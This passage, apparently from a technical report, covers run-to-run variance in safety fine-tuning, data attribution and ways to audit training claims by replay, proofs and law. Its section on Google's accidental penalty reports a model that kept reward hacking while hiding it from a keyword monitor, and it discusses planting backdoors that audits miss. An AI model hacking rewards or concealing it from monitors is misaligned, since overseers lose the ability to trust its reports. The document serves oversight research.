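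In the same runs, fine-tuning clearly changed the language the models reasoned in. The original models never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 attempts, even when the question was in Greek. After fine-tuning, the released models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time, and the typical reasoning text was entirely Greek with all three seeds. One run would have been enough to attribute that change to the fine-tuning. A noise floor therefore applies only to the behaviour it was measured on, and a stable accuracy score wouldn't show that refusals are stable.

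### Branching from a shared checkpoint

Researchers can remove some of the noise by saving a checkpoint late in training, continuing from it in several ways and comparing the results. All the branches share the same chance effects from the earlier part of the run, so those effects cancel out in the comparison. The branches also have less time to drift apart. Experiments by Kwok and colleagues suggest that a late change causes less arbitrary divergence than an early one.

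In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) used this design to test whether the text used last in pretraining affects safety. They took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B after about 49 billion tokens and trained six branches from it for another 500 million. Each branch was trained on one of six kinds of text: two kinds of filtered web text, discussion of values and AI behaviour, mathematics, synthetic educational text, or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. All six then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse, followed by the same preference optimization on general-purpose answers.

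After supervised fine-tuning, the branches were within about a point of one another on refusals, instruction following and general ability. Preference optimization then made all of them refuse less. Lu and colleagues measured this loss, which they call refusal erosion:

erosion = refusal rate before preference optimization − refusal rate after it

The table compares the safety branch with a web branch, averaged over three seeds, on three sets of harmful prompts.

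| Prompts | Erosion, web branch | Erosion, safety branch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points | 3.3 points |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points | 5.2 points |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 points | 35.7 points | 16.2 points |
| Average | 32.2 points | 24.0 points | 8.2 points |

The average difference had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points across seeds. The other four branches gained little or no protection compared with the web branch. The second web branch works much like a placebo. If any change of text could produce an 8-point difference by chance, some of these branches should have shown one too.

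Lu and colleagues also trained two branches on the same web and safety text in opposite orders, and the protection appeared only when the safety text came last. They found the same effect in a second model family, Pythia, and when they replaced preference optimization with reinforcement learning on a mathematics task. The effect nearly vanished when they branched from a checkpoint already trained on about four trillion tokens, to which 500 million more is a very small addition. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", but the results matched WildGuard's classifications on 97 to 99% of answers.

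This is much stronger evidence than a single pair of runs, but the 0.9-point figure understates the uncertainty. The three seeds covered fine-tuning, preference optimization and evaluation, but not training on the 500 million tokens that distinguished the branches. All the OLMo branches in the table also share the same early training, so the experiment shows the effect of safety text only from that starting point. Branching from several independently pretrained checkpoints would show how much the effect varies. Testing the models only after supervised fine-tuning would have led to the conclusion that the choice of text made no difference.

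### Tracing one run's data with replay

Branching works for a few choices, but an investigator may want to know which of a million training examples mattered. Data-attribution methods estimate this without retraining for each one. In MAGIC, every training example i has a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the example counts fully and 0 if the run leaves it out. The method calculates how the outcome f would respond to a tiny change in each weight and extends that response in a straight line:

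f̂(w) = f(1) + Σ (wᵢ − 1) × ∂f/∂wᵢ

Here f(1) is the outcome with all the data. If the outcome is the loss on a test question, and the derivative for one example is −0.02, the method predicts that removing that example would raise the loss by 0.02. It predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up the individual effects.

Calculating these derivatives, together called a metagradient, means working backwards through the run from the last step to the first. That requires the model's state at every step, which is usually too much to store. MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY, from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which saves a few states and regenerates the others. REPLAY restarts from the nearest earlier saved state and repeats the updates up to the step it needs, according to *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to find the most helpful demonstrations for imitation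 learning. For a run of 1,000 steps, one setting keeps roughly 30 states at a time and takes about four times as much computation as training once. The regenerated states match those of the original run only if training is deterministic.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by removing random sets of training examples, retraining each time and comparing the predicted ranking of losses with the real one. A perfect match scores 1. When they removed 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning a two-billion-parameter language model. Earlier methods scored about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on the language model. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as they removed more of the data, up to 20%, because a linear approximation is accurate only near the original run.

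The method also works only if the outcome changes smoothly with the data. In the one-weight model, once a run has settled at −1, a slightly different start would almost always have led to −1 as well, so the derivative is practically zero. MAGIC would therefore predict that removing the decisive example changes nothing, but removing it moves the result from −1 to 1. The opposite problem occurs earlier in the run, where the derivative has grown to about a million after 145 steps.

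Something similar seems to happen in real pretraining. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), the backward calculation for a full run of an 86-million-parameter model produced numbers too large to store. With those numbers capped, the predictions scored only 0.17 to 0.22, close to chance. For a 152-million-parameter model, predictions over four separate stretches of 100 steps scored 0.86 to 0.99. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but this leaves out the effect of the earliest data. Replay-based attribution therefore looks much more promising for fine-tuning than for tracing a behaviour through a whole pretraining run.

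Safety questions add further difficulties. The tests measured loss, which changes smoothly, but a judge's labels on sampled answers do not, so an investigator would have to use a smooth substitute, such as the probability of a standard refusal. Each metagradient also takes three to five times as much compute as training and covers only one outcome. That is manageable for an average over many prompts, but a separate metagradient for each of Chang and colleagues' 3,212 jailbreak prompts would take about 10,000 to 16,000 times as much compute as training once. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to reduce the compute needed by handling many outcomes together.

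### Predicting the spread of outcomes

MAGIC can be used to answer the investigator's question. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging its predictions over many seeds would also answer the developer's. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that an average can still miss important effects. They treat each run as one draw from a distribution of possible models and ask how removing some data would change the whole distribution.

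Suppose one dataset always produces models that comply with 10% of harmful requests, while another produces 5% in half of its runs and 15% in the other half. The averages are equal, but a company that trains and releases a single model takes a larger risk with the second dataset. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore measure changes in the variance as well as the mean. They also measure the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the old outcomes would have to move to match the new ones.

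Their method trains a model several times, calculates how each finished model would change without the chosen data, and compares the changed results with the originals. In a test on a small dataset about the strength of concrete, the predicted outcomes were closer than the original models' outcomes to those of models the team actually retrained. In a toy problem, one example had the largest effect on the average result and a different one had the largest effect on the distribution. Removing the second example barely moved the average but made the results much more variable. The team also predicted that removing certain handwritten digits from a standard image dataset would make results less variable, and retraining confirmed this.

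These experiments are tiny and none of them measures refusals, but they help explain why earlier attempts to predict the effect of removing one training example often failed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this effect is usually so small compared with the variation between runs that even a good prediction will look wrong unless researchers retrain the model many times.

### Google's accidental penalty

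In practice, attribution often starts with a mistake rather than a planned experiment. In October 2026, Google disclosed that a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to explain that Google avoids penalizing written reasoning because a model may learn to hide its hacking instead of stopping.

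In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) describes Google's analysis of an existing small run that was not part of any production model. During training, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related terms in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

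If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model openly mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, a drop of only about 10%. Its use of hacking terms fell by 61%, so it probably still mentioned most of its hacks, but in fewer or less obvious words. A monitor that searches for hacking terms would have shown a large improvement while hacking was increasing.

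One run isn't enough to tell whether the penalty changed the model's reasoning, which could have changed during training anyway. Google therefore looked at "a comparable run after thought visibility was removed", in which the written reasoning was no longer exposed to the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, especially since penalising visible hacking directly discourages the model from writing about it.

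The comparison is weaker evidence for the other changes. In the passage Cheng quotes, Google uses the second run only to explain the fall in mentions, not the rise in hacking or in the silent share. "Comparable" runs may also not be identical, and one run of each kind can't show how much such runs normally differ. The timing of reward hacking can vary widely between seeds, which could affect how often a model has any hacking to mention.

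Another training choice can produce a similar result. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced an earlier experiment with open models and added a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting behaviour. The models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Google's comparison rules out the KL penalty as an explanation only if both runs used the same penalty or neither used one.

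An exact replay of Google's run without the misplaced penalty would show whether that one model would have kept mentioning its hacks. But Google's policy of not penalizing written reasoning depends on what such penalties usually do. Several pairs of runs would be more informative about that, with each pair branching from a shared checkpoint and differing only in the penalty. A large effect would take few runs to detect. If the penalty raises the share of hacks the model doesn't mention by 25 percentage points, and that share varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, about five runs with the penalty and five without would have a 90% chance of detecting the increase.

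## Checking a developer's training claims by replaying the run

Outsiders usually have to trust a developer's account of how it trained a model. If the developer has kept a record of the run, outsiders can test part of that account by replaying the run.

### Committing before the audit

The developer first has to commit to the record by publishing hashes of it. A hash reveals almost nothing about the data behind it, but anyone who later receives the data can check that the two match. The audit then works like this:

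1. The developer publishes hashes of the training data, code, settings and seeds, and of the model's state throughout the run.
2. After the run, the auditor picks segments at random.
3. The developer hands over the data for each segment and the checkpoint from its start, and the auditor checks both against the hashes.
4. The auditor re-executes the segment and compares the result with the next recorded state.

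The developer has to commit to the hashes before the auditor chooses which segments to replay, because a developer who knew the choices in advance could run only those segments honestly. A long run produces many hashes, which the developer can combine in a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, remains. For the 80,957 steps of Open-1B, the tree would have 17 levels, so the developer could prove that any one step belongs to the published root by supplying 17 other hashes.

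Each replay starts from a recorded state, so it can expose a false record only for the steps it covers. Suppose a developer adds undeclared text at step 500 and trains honestly from then on. Replaying step 500 with the declared data doesn't match the recorded result, but replaying step 501 does, because it starts from the state that the undeclared text helped produce. An auditor who replays only the end of the run would miss the added text.

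### Early schemes with a tolerance

Early schemes accepted approximate matches, because ordinary training rarely repeats exactly. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, describe one from 2021 called proof-of-learning, which aimed to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The auditor retrains between two checkpoints and measures the error relative to how far the weights moved:

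error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / [½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)]

Here W₀ is the first checkpoint, W is the recorded second checkpoint, Ŵ is the auditor's version of it, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. If the weights moved a distance of 10 in both the original and the replay, and the final weights are 0.1 apart, the error is 1%. The auditor accepts the segment if the error is below a chosen limit. Researchers have since defeated some checks of this kind.

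In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed proof-of-training-data, a way to verify what data produced a model. They noticed that a language model briefly becomes unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. Their memorization score for a passage is the average loss on unseen text minus the loss on the passage. If those losses are 3.0 and 2.8, the score is 0.2. In tests on GPT-2 and the Pythia models, scores were on average highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model had trained on the passages, then faded. An auditor can check every segment of the run for that peak using a small sample of the text, and reserve compute-intensive retraining for segments that look suspicious.

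The scheme also derives the random seed from the dataset, so the developer can't freely choose the initial weights or the data order. The checks can use as little as 1.3% of the original run's compute. But Choi and colleagues accept that a method that uses so little compute will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples. This is a serious gap if, as Donaghy and colleagues argue, a few examples are enough to plant a backdoor.

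### Recording the close calls

For an exact check, the auditor's replay must match the developer's run bit for bit, even on a different chip. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the developer and auditor both compute in 64-bit precision and round each layer's output to 32 bits. Two GPUs usually differ only in the last digits of the 64-bit result, which the rounding removes.

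Rounding can still give different results when a value is almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. To take a simpler example with whole numbers, the trainer's GPU might calculate 2.4999 and round it to 2, while the auditor's calculates 2.5001 and rounds it to 3. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer logs that it rounded down, and the auditor follows the log and also gets 2.

Copying every rounding decision would cause new errors. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both should round to 2. But the trainer rounds down, and an auditor who copied that would get 1. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when the value is close to the halfway point, and otherwise logs "ignore".

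Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch and fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on Shakespeare. They used three types of NVIDIA GPU (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti), and the final weights matched exactly for every pairing of trainer and auditor. With their prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

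The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per training step, or fewer than one in ten million logged values. The trainer can't tell which values will need correcting, because that depends on the auditor's GPU, so the log has to cover them all. Even after compression, the log for GPT-2 took 18 megabytes per 512-token step. At the same rate per token, a run as long as Open-1B's would need about 14 petabytes of logs, and Open-1B is a much larger model than GPT-2.

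The method also assumes that the GPUs' results never differ by more than the extra precision can absorb. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verde* that this is not guaranteed. Because the auditor follows the log when a value could round either way, a dishonest trainer has a little freedom in what it records there. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is not enough freedom to plant a backdoor of the trainer's choosing, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

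### Settling a disagreement

The scheme is "optimistic" because the client accepts the trained model unless an auditor challenges it. The auditor then repeats the whole run and compares its Merkle roots with the trainer's. If the roots differ, the client or a court still doesn't know which of the two made the mistake.

The developer and the auditor can use binary search to find where their results first disagree. They compare hashes halfway through the run. If the hashes match, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first half. They repeat this until they reach a checkpoint they agree on followed immediately by one they don't. For a run with 80,957 recorded steps, this takes at most 17 comparisons. A judge then needs to re-execute only the stretch between those two checkpoints, which will also expose an auditor who makes a false accusation.

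Verde, from Open-1B's developer Gensyn, reduces the judge's work further. It builds on a method called refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same training job to two or more companies. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power follows two stages to find out who is wrong.

- To find the training step, the companies compare a small number of checkpoints, retrain the stretch where they first disagree, and compare more closely spaced checkpoints within it. With 20 checkpoints per round, four rounds are enough for 80,957 steps. The companies repeat 1/20 of the run, then 1/400, and so on, which adds up to about 5%.
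- To find the operation, each company lists the operations in that step, such as matrix multiplications, with hashes of their inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first entry that differs.

The referee's next step depends on what differs. If the companies list different operations, the referee checks them against the client's model design. If the inputs differ, the referee checks which input came from the checkpoint or from the output of an earlier operation. The referee has to calculate something only if the outputs differ, and then only that single operation.

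This guarantees the right answer as long as at least one company is honest. If all of them return the same wrong answer, no dispute arises and the client doesn't find out about the error. Arun and colleagues therefore want companies that are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as they might if they rented the same data centre.

Verde also requires all honest participants to get identical bits, so it uses an early version of RepOps. That version worked only in FP32 and on one GPU at a time. Training a one-billion-parameter Llama model with it took 67% longer than usual on an A100 and 374% longer on the smaller T4. Two companies each training the model this way on A100s would together use about 3.3 times as much GPU time as one ordinary run.

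Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes a cheaper arrangement in which one company trains the model and a second repeats a single randomly chosen interval. A large fine is supposed to deter cheating. If p is the chance of being caught, G is what the cheat gains if nobody notices, and F is the fine, cheating doesn't pay when

pF > (1 − p)G

If the second company repeats one of 810 intervals and the first has cheated in one, the chance of catching the cheat is 1/810. Deterring a cheat worth $1,000 would then take a fine of more than $809,000. Such a fine might stop a contractor from cutting corners, but it won't stop a developer to whom a hidden backdoor is worth more than any fine.

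### Could different data give the same weights?

A bitwise match would mean much less if a developer could easily find harmless data that produce exactly the same weights as the real data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) argued that two datasets with nothing in common can produce weights so similar that a computer stores them identically.

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) found conditions that an auditor can check efficiently at a given checkpoint. If the conditions hold, no second set of samples could have led to the same weights at that step. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, they report that the conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled, including ones that earlier methods had classed as forgeable. They compare unforgeability to collision resistance, which makes it impractical to find two files with the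 same hash.

The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by "the same". The earlier work allowed small errors, while Baluta and colleagues require exact equality. They also showed that small errors grow during training into clearly different models. But *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that if the loss is shaped like a smooth bowl, replacing an example with one that has nearly the same gradient leaves the model nearly unchanged. Neural networks rarely have such a simple loss, so this result gives little reason to trust checks that allow small errors, or to worry about exact ones.

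Exact equality is also hard for an honest developer to achieve. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, achieved it when they repeated deterministic training on the same type of GPU, but not when they switched between an RTX 4090 and a V100. An auditor who requires it therefore needs either the original type of hardware or one of the exact methods described above.

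Suliman and colleagues also point out that Baluta's analysis covers only the ways of choosing substitute data that earlier researchers had used. They asked whether any other data could work. For fully connected networks, a simple kind of classifier, they proved that two different examples can never give the same gradient when each batch contains one example. Larger batches can differ and still give the same gradient. For example, a batch of 32 images with 784 pixels each has 25,088 adjustable pixel values. If the network's first layer has 8 units, 6,528 equations are enough to keep the gradient fixed, so infinitely many altered batches give the same gradient. With 100 units there would be 81,600 equations, and this argument would no longer guarantee that such a batch exists.

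Most of those altered batches aren't valid images, because real pixels take only 256 brightness values. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a valid batch may be computationally infeasible. Text is even more restrictive, since a token can't be changed by a tiny amount. A rough count for Open-1B also suggests that two batches with exactly the same gradient need not exist, because there are far more possible gradients than possible batches. One batch of 4.7 million tokens contains about 80 million bits of text, assuming 17 bits per token, while its FP32 gradient has about 51 billion bits. This doesn't prove that a language model's training record is unique, but to fake an exact match, a dishonest developer would need to carry out a search that nobody is known to be able to do.

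### How many steps to replay

An auditor who replays only some of the steps can miss the altered ones. If m of N steps are false and the auditor replays k steps at random, the chance of finding at least one false step is approximately

1 − (1 − k/N)^m

Suppose an auditor replays 1,000 randomly chosen steps from a run of 80,957. If only one step in the run is false, the auditor has about a 1.2% chance of finding it. If 100 are false, the chance of finding at least one is about 71%.

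| Altered steps | Chance of finding one by replaying 1,000 | Steps to replay for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | About 76,900 |
| 10 | 12% | About 21,000 |
| 100 | 71% | About 2,400 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | About 240 |

Sampling is therefore good at catching a developer who skipped a tenth of the training or used a very different dataset, but poor at catching a few poisoned examples, which could all fit in one training step of Open-1B.

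These figures also assume that the auditor can start at any step. Because Open-1B's checkpoints are 100 steps apart, an auditor would realistically replay ten whole intervals instead, which would take about ten days on a single H100. The chance of finding at least one of 100 altered steps is still about 73% if they are all in different intervals, but it falls to 1.2% if they are all in the same one. Saving the state at every step would let the auditor start anywhere, but the weights and the optimizer's two running averages take about 19 gigabytes in FP32, so the whole run would need about 1.6 petabytes of storage.

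### Many auditors

Donaghy and colleagues propose splitting the run among independent auditors, which would avoid the need to sample. If 810 auditors each replay a different one of Open-1B's 810 intervals between checkpoints, together they check every step and would catch even a single altered one.

The 810 auditors need to coordinate to cover every interval. If each chose one at random, about 37% of the intervals would remain unchecked, and covering them all would take about 5,900 auditors on average. A public list of finished intervals avoids most of the duplicate checks.

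Some auditors might also lie. A false report of a match is more dangerous than a false report of a mismatch, because it discourages others from checking, whereas anyone can disprove a false mismatch by replaying the interval. One remedy is to assign each interval to several auditors at random, since auditors who choose their own could volunteer for the ones the developer falsified. If a tenth of all auditors would lie for the developer, the chance that three randomly assigned auditors all lie about a particular interval is 0.1%.

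Collective auditing works for Open-1B because Gensyn published the data, checkpoints and training code. A company that keeps its weights and data secret can't let hundreds of outsiders replay its run.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer show that it followed a declared procedure without revealing its weights or data. The developer commits cryptographically to both and writes the calculation as a long list of equations. The auditor then sends random challenges. If the equations don't hold, the developer has only a negligible chance of answering correctly.

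A matrix multiplication consists of many sums. A method called sumcheck turns a claim about a sum of a billion terms into about 30 short rounds of challenge and response. Functions such as exponentials don't fit this form well, so the prover shows that each input appears with its output in an agreed table. The auditor's work can take less than a second, but the prover has to account for every intermediate value in the training step.

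*VeriLoRA* (2025) presents what it calls the first zero-knowledge proof system for fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on while the original weights stay fixed. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) cite its figures in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step took two to four minutes on an A100, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same slowdown applied to Open-1B's 27.8 days of pretraining, the proof would take about 76 years on the same cluster.

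Proving full training is harder than proving LoRA fine-tuning because every weight changes. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, an earlier system, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image classifier with only 10 million parameters. Some systems reduce the work by proving less. VeriML, for instance, proves only randomly chosen steps, which brings back the sampling problem.

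A developer that has committed to its data can also use proofs to answer questions about that data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. Auditors can later ask the developer to evaluate a function of their choice.

Liang and colleagues check a finished model's test score instead of its training history. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test text, so it can't adjust the model to suit the test. The developer then proves what score the model gets on that text. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, the operations the researchers measured took 41 to 59 seconds to prove, regardless of the length of training. The score could be a safety measure, such as the loss on a set of refusals. This comes closer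 to certifying a safety-relevant outcome than a replay does, but it doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

### Do proofs need identical bits?

Most zero-knowledge systems avoid rounding differences by converting the model's numbers to integers. Their proofs therefore cover an integer version of the training step rather than the floating-point calculation the GPU performed. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that an integer proof isn't good enough for checking a real training run.

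In a June 2026 blueprint, the developer trains normally in floating point and publishes hashes that commit it to its intermediate results, while a device on the network independently records what the machines send one another. When the auditor picks a step, the developer repeats it and proves that selected numbers follow from the committed ones under the GPU's rounding rules. The repeated step has to reproduce the original bits, so training must be deterministic. The blueprint reports that determinism added 1.6 to 8.2% overhead for a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. It estimates that hashing would bring the total overhead to about 2 to 10%, not counting the proofs.

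The auditor checks 4,605 randomly chosen entries of a result. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 10⁻²⁰. If only one in a million is wrong, the chance of finding any is about 0.5%. This method, too, is therefore much better at catching changes to many entries than changes to a few.

The design keeps the model's architecture secret, since the auditor sees only a hash of it. But nobody has built the whole system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. They consider proving the backward pass at a realistic scale the riskiest problem, because failure would force them to redesign the protocol. The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning.

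Trusted hardware runs the program in a protected area of the chip and signs a statement identifying that program. This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, and it doesn't require determinism, because nobody repeats the calculation. But the auditor has to trust the chip's maker. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU, and Gensyn notes that most GPUs lack the feature. A signature also wouldn't reveal the silent errors that ByteDance and others have found in their chips.

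| Method | Extra computation | What the auditor sees | Needs identical bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying parts of a run like Open-1B's | Training 5 to 7 times slower, plus the replayed steps | Data and weights | Yes |
| Logged rounding | Training 1.2 to 1.4 times slower, plus a full repeat by the auditor | Data and weights | Yes, with help from the log |
| Verde | At least two full runs, each slower than usual | Data, the model design and disputed values | Yes |
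| Zero-knowledge proof of a LoRA step | About 1,000 times the step itself | Hashes and a proof | No, but it proves an integer version |
| Zero-knowledge blueprint | An estimated 2 to 10% during training, plus the proofs | Hashes and a proof | Yes |
| Trusted hardware | Some slowdown | A signed statement | No |

### What a perfect match leaves open

If auditors replay every step of a run and every bit matches, they know which data the model learned from, but not whether those data are harmless. The developer may have declared a poisoned document without knowing it was poisoned, or may have declared it knowingly, expecting auditors to miss it. Reading Open-1B's 400 billion tokens at 250 words a minute, without a break, would take one person about 2,300 years. Software can search the data much faster, but auditors have to tell it what to look for.

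A match also gives no evidence about runs the developer didn't declare. A company could train ten models from one recipe and publish the record of the safest. Given the variation Chang and colleagues found between runs, the best of ten would typically comply with harmful requests about 5 percentage points less often than the recipe's average. That model may really be safer, but its record would make the recipe look better than it is. Deriving the seed from the dataset doesn't prevent this, because changing one document gives a new seed. The company could also train a separate model on other machines.

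The audited model may not be the one that people use. Anyone who downloads the weights can compare their hash with the recorded one, but users of an online service can't. Xia and colleagues note that a provider might quietly serve a smaller or more heavily compressed model. Checking for this requires evidence about the model's answers, such as a record that an auditor can test with Cankaya's emulator, or a zero-knowledge proof for each answer. Zero-knowledge proofs are getting faster to produce. An earlier system took over 13 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens, while the company Attestable now reports proving 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. If the provider fine-tuned the model after the audited run, the fine-tuning needs its own audit.

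A model may be unsafe even when the data, the run and the deployed weights are all as declared. The auditor still has to test how it behaves, and a replay that matches doesn't make those tests more thorough. But if the tests find a problem, the replay lets the auditor search for the cause in the declared data and code without wondering whether the developer also used something else.

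## What laws and verification proposals require

No current law on frontier AI appears to require developers to be able to reproduce a training run bit for bit. Lawmakers mostly ask developers to describe their safety tests and report the results. Proposals for international agreements rely more on replaying training, though often to check how a country used its chips rather than how a particular model came to behave as it does.

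### New York's replication clause

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which New York's governor signed in December 2025, came closest to legally requiring repeatability. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to record their safety tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure" and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years.

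Replicating a procedure doesn't mean getting the same result. Suppose a developer finds that its model complies with 4% of 2,000 harmful requests. An outside tester follows the same procedure with 2,000 other requests of the same kind and gets 5%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 2,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000) ≈ 0.66 percentage points

The gap is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. For the same reason, the tester couldn't tell if the developer had lowered its score by a point. With 20,000 requests each, the standard error would fall to about 0.2 points, and chance would no longer be a good explanation for the gap.

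New York later removed the clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the governor signed an overhauled version of the law on March 27, 2026. The new text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the old article and has no replication requirement for tests or training.

| | 2025 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
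| Safety tests | Keep records that let third parties replicate the procedure | Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Retention | While the model is in use, plus five years | Five years, for anything redacted from a published document |
| Release of a model | Banned if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban on that ground |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

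The 2026 text forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception would probably cover a developer who honestly reported a test result that later changed when someone reran the test on other hardware. A replay could still be useful evidence if a developer had lied about how it trained a model and the lie concerned catastrophic risk.

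New York could also restore the replication clause without a new law, because the office that administers the act may consider further reporting requirements. That office has opened registration for large developers, and the attorney general has announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

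It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Open-1B took about 3.9 × 10²¹ operations by the usual estimate of six per weight per token, roughly 26,000 times less than the threshold. A duty to make covered models replayable would therefore apply only to runs far larger than any that outsiders are known to have been able to replay.

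### Other laws and bills

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to post material changes within 30 days, according to a comparison on JD Supra. Cooley notes that the new version of New York's law closely follows SB 53 in many respects, so California's law probably has no replication clause either.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with an act that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An auditor can do this without regenerating any weights. But annual audits, unlike a one-off publication, give outsiders a regular occasion to ask for training records.

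The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter of safety and security commitments for developers. The European Commission says that this chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has written a template for safety frameworks that draws on the code. The template lists "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility" as scientific standards for evaluations. The reproducibility standard calls for tests to be repeatable but does not require the same of training. A developer could largely meet it by recording the prompts, sampling settings, scorer and serving setup, and by reporting error bars.

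Following the code is optional, and developers may show compliance with the underlying law in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. It might use those powers to ask how a developer trained a model, but the developer could seldom reproduce the training run exactly from records that weren't designed for replay.

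Federal bills in the United States have also concentrated on documents and audits. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since revised it, and it had not become law by early December. A separate bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) describes a standard template for documenting models, which includes evaluation results and the cutoff date of the training data. The official in charge could add other items. The cutoff date is almost no help in replaying a training run, because a replay needs the exact training text in its original order.

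Government evaluators can test a finished model without a record of its training. They would need the record only to find out why the model failed or whether the developer described the training truthfully.

### Replay as a way of counting chips

Rival governments negotiating an agreement face a different problem, because each may suspect the other of secretly training a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how to show that known data centres are not running a large training job. Under what they call compute accounting, a data centre records everything its chips do. Inspectors rerun part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The inspected country then argues that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

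For example, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. Inspectors would have to account for at least 68% of the chip-hours to rule out such a run, and about 97% to rule out a run one-tenth that size.

Small numerical differences matter less when inspectors check chip-hours than when they search for a backdoor. A few poisoned documents hardly change the chip-hours, so inspectors could often accept an approximate match. They couldn't be too lenient, though, because Cankaya found that a replay with a tolerance can miss undeclared requests processed alongside declared ones.

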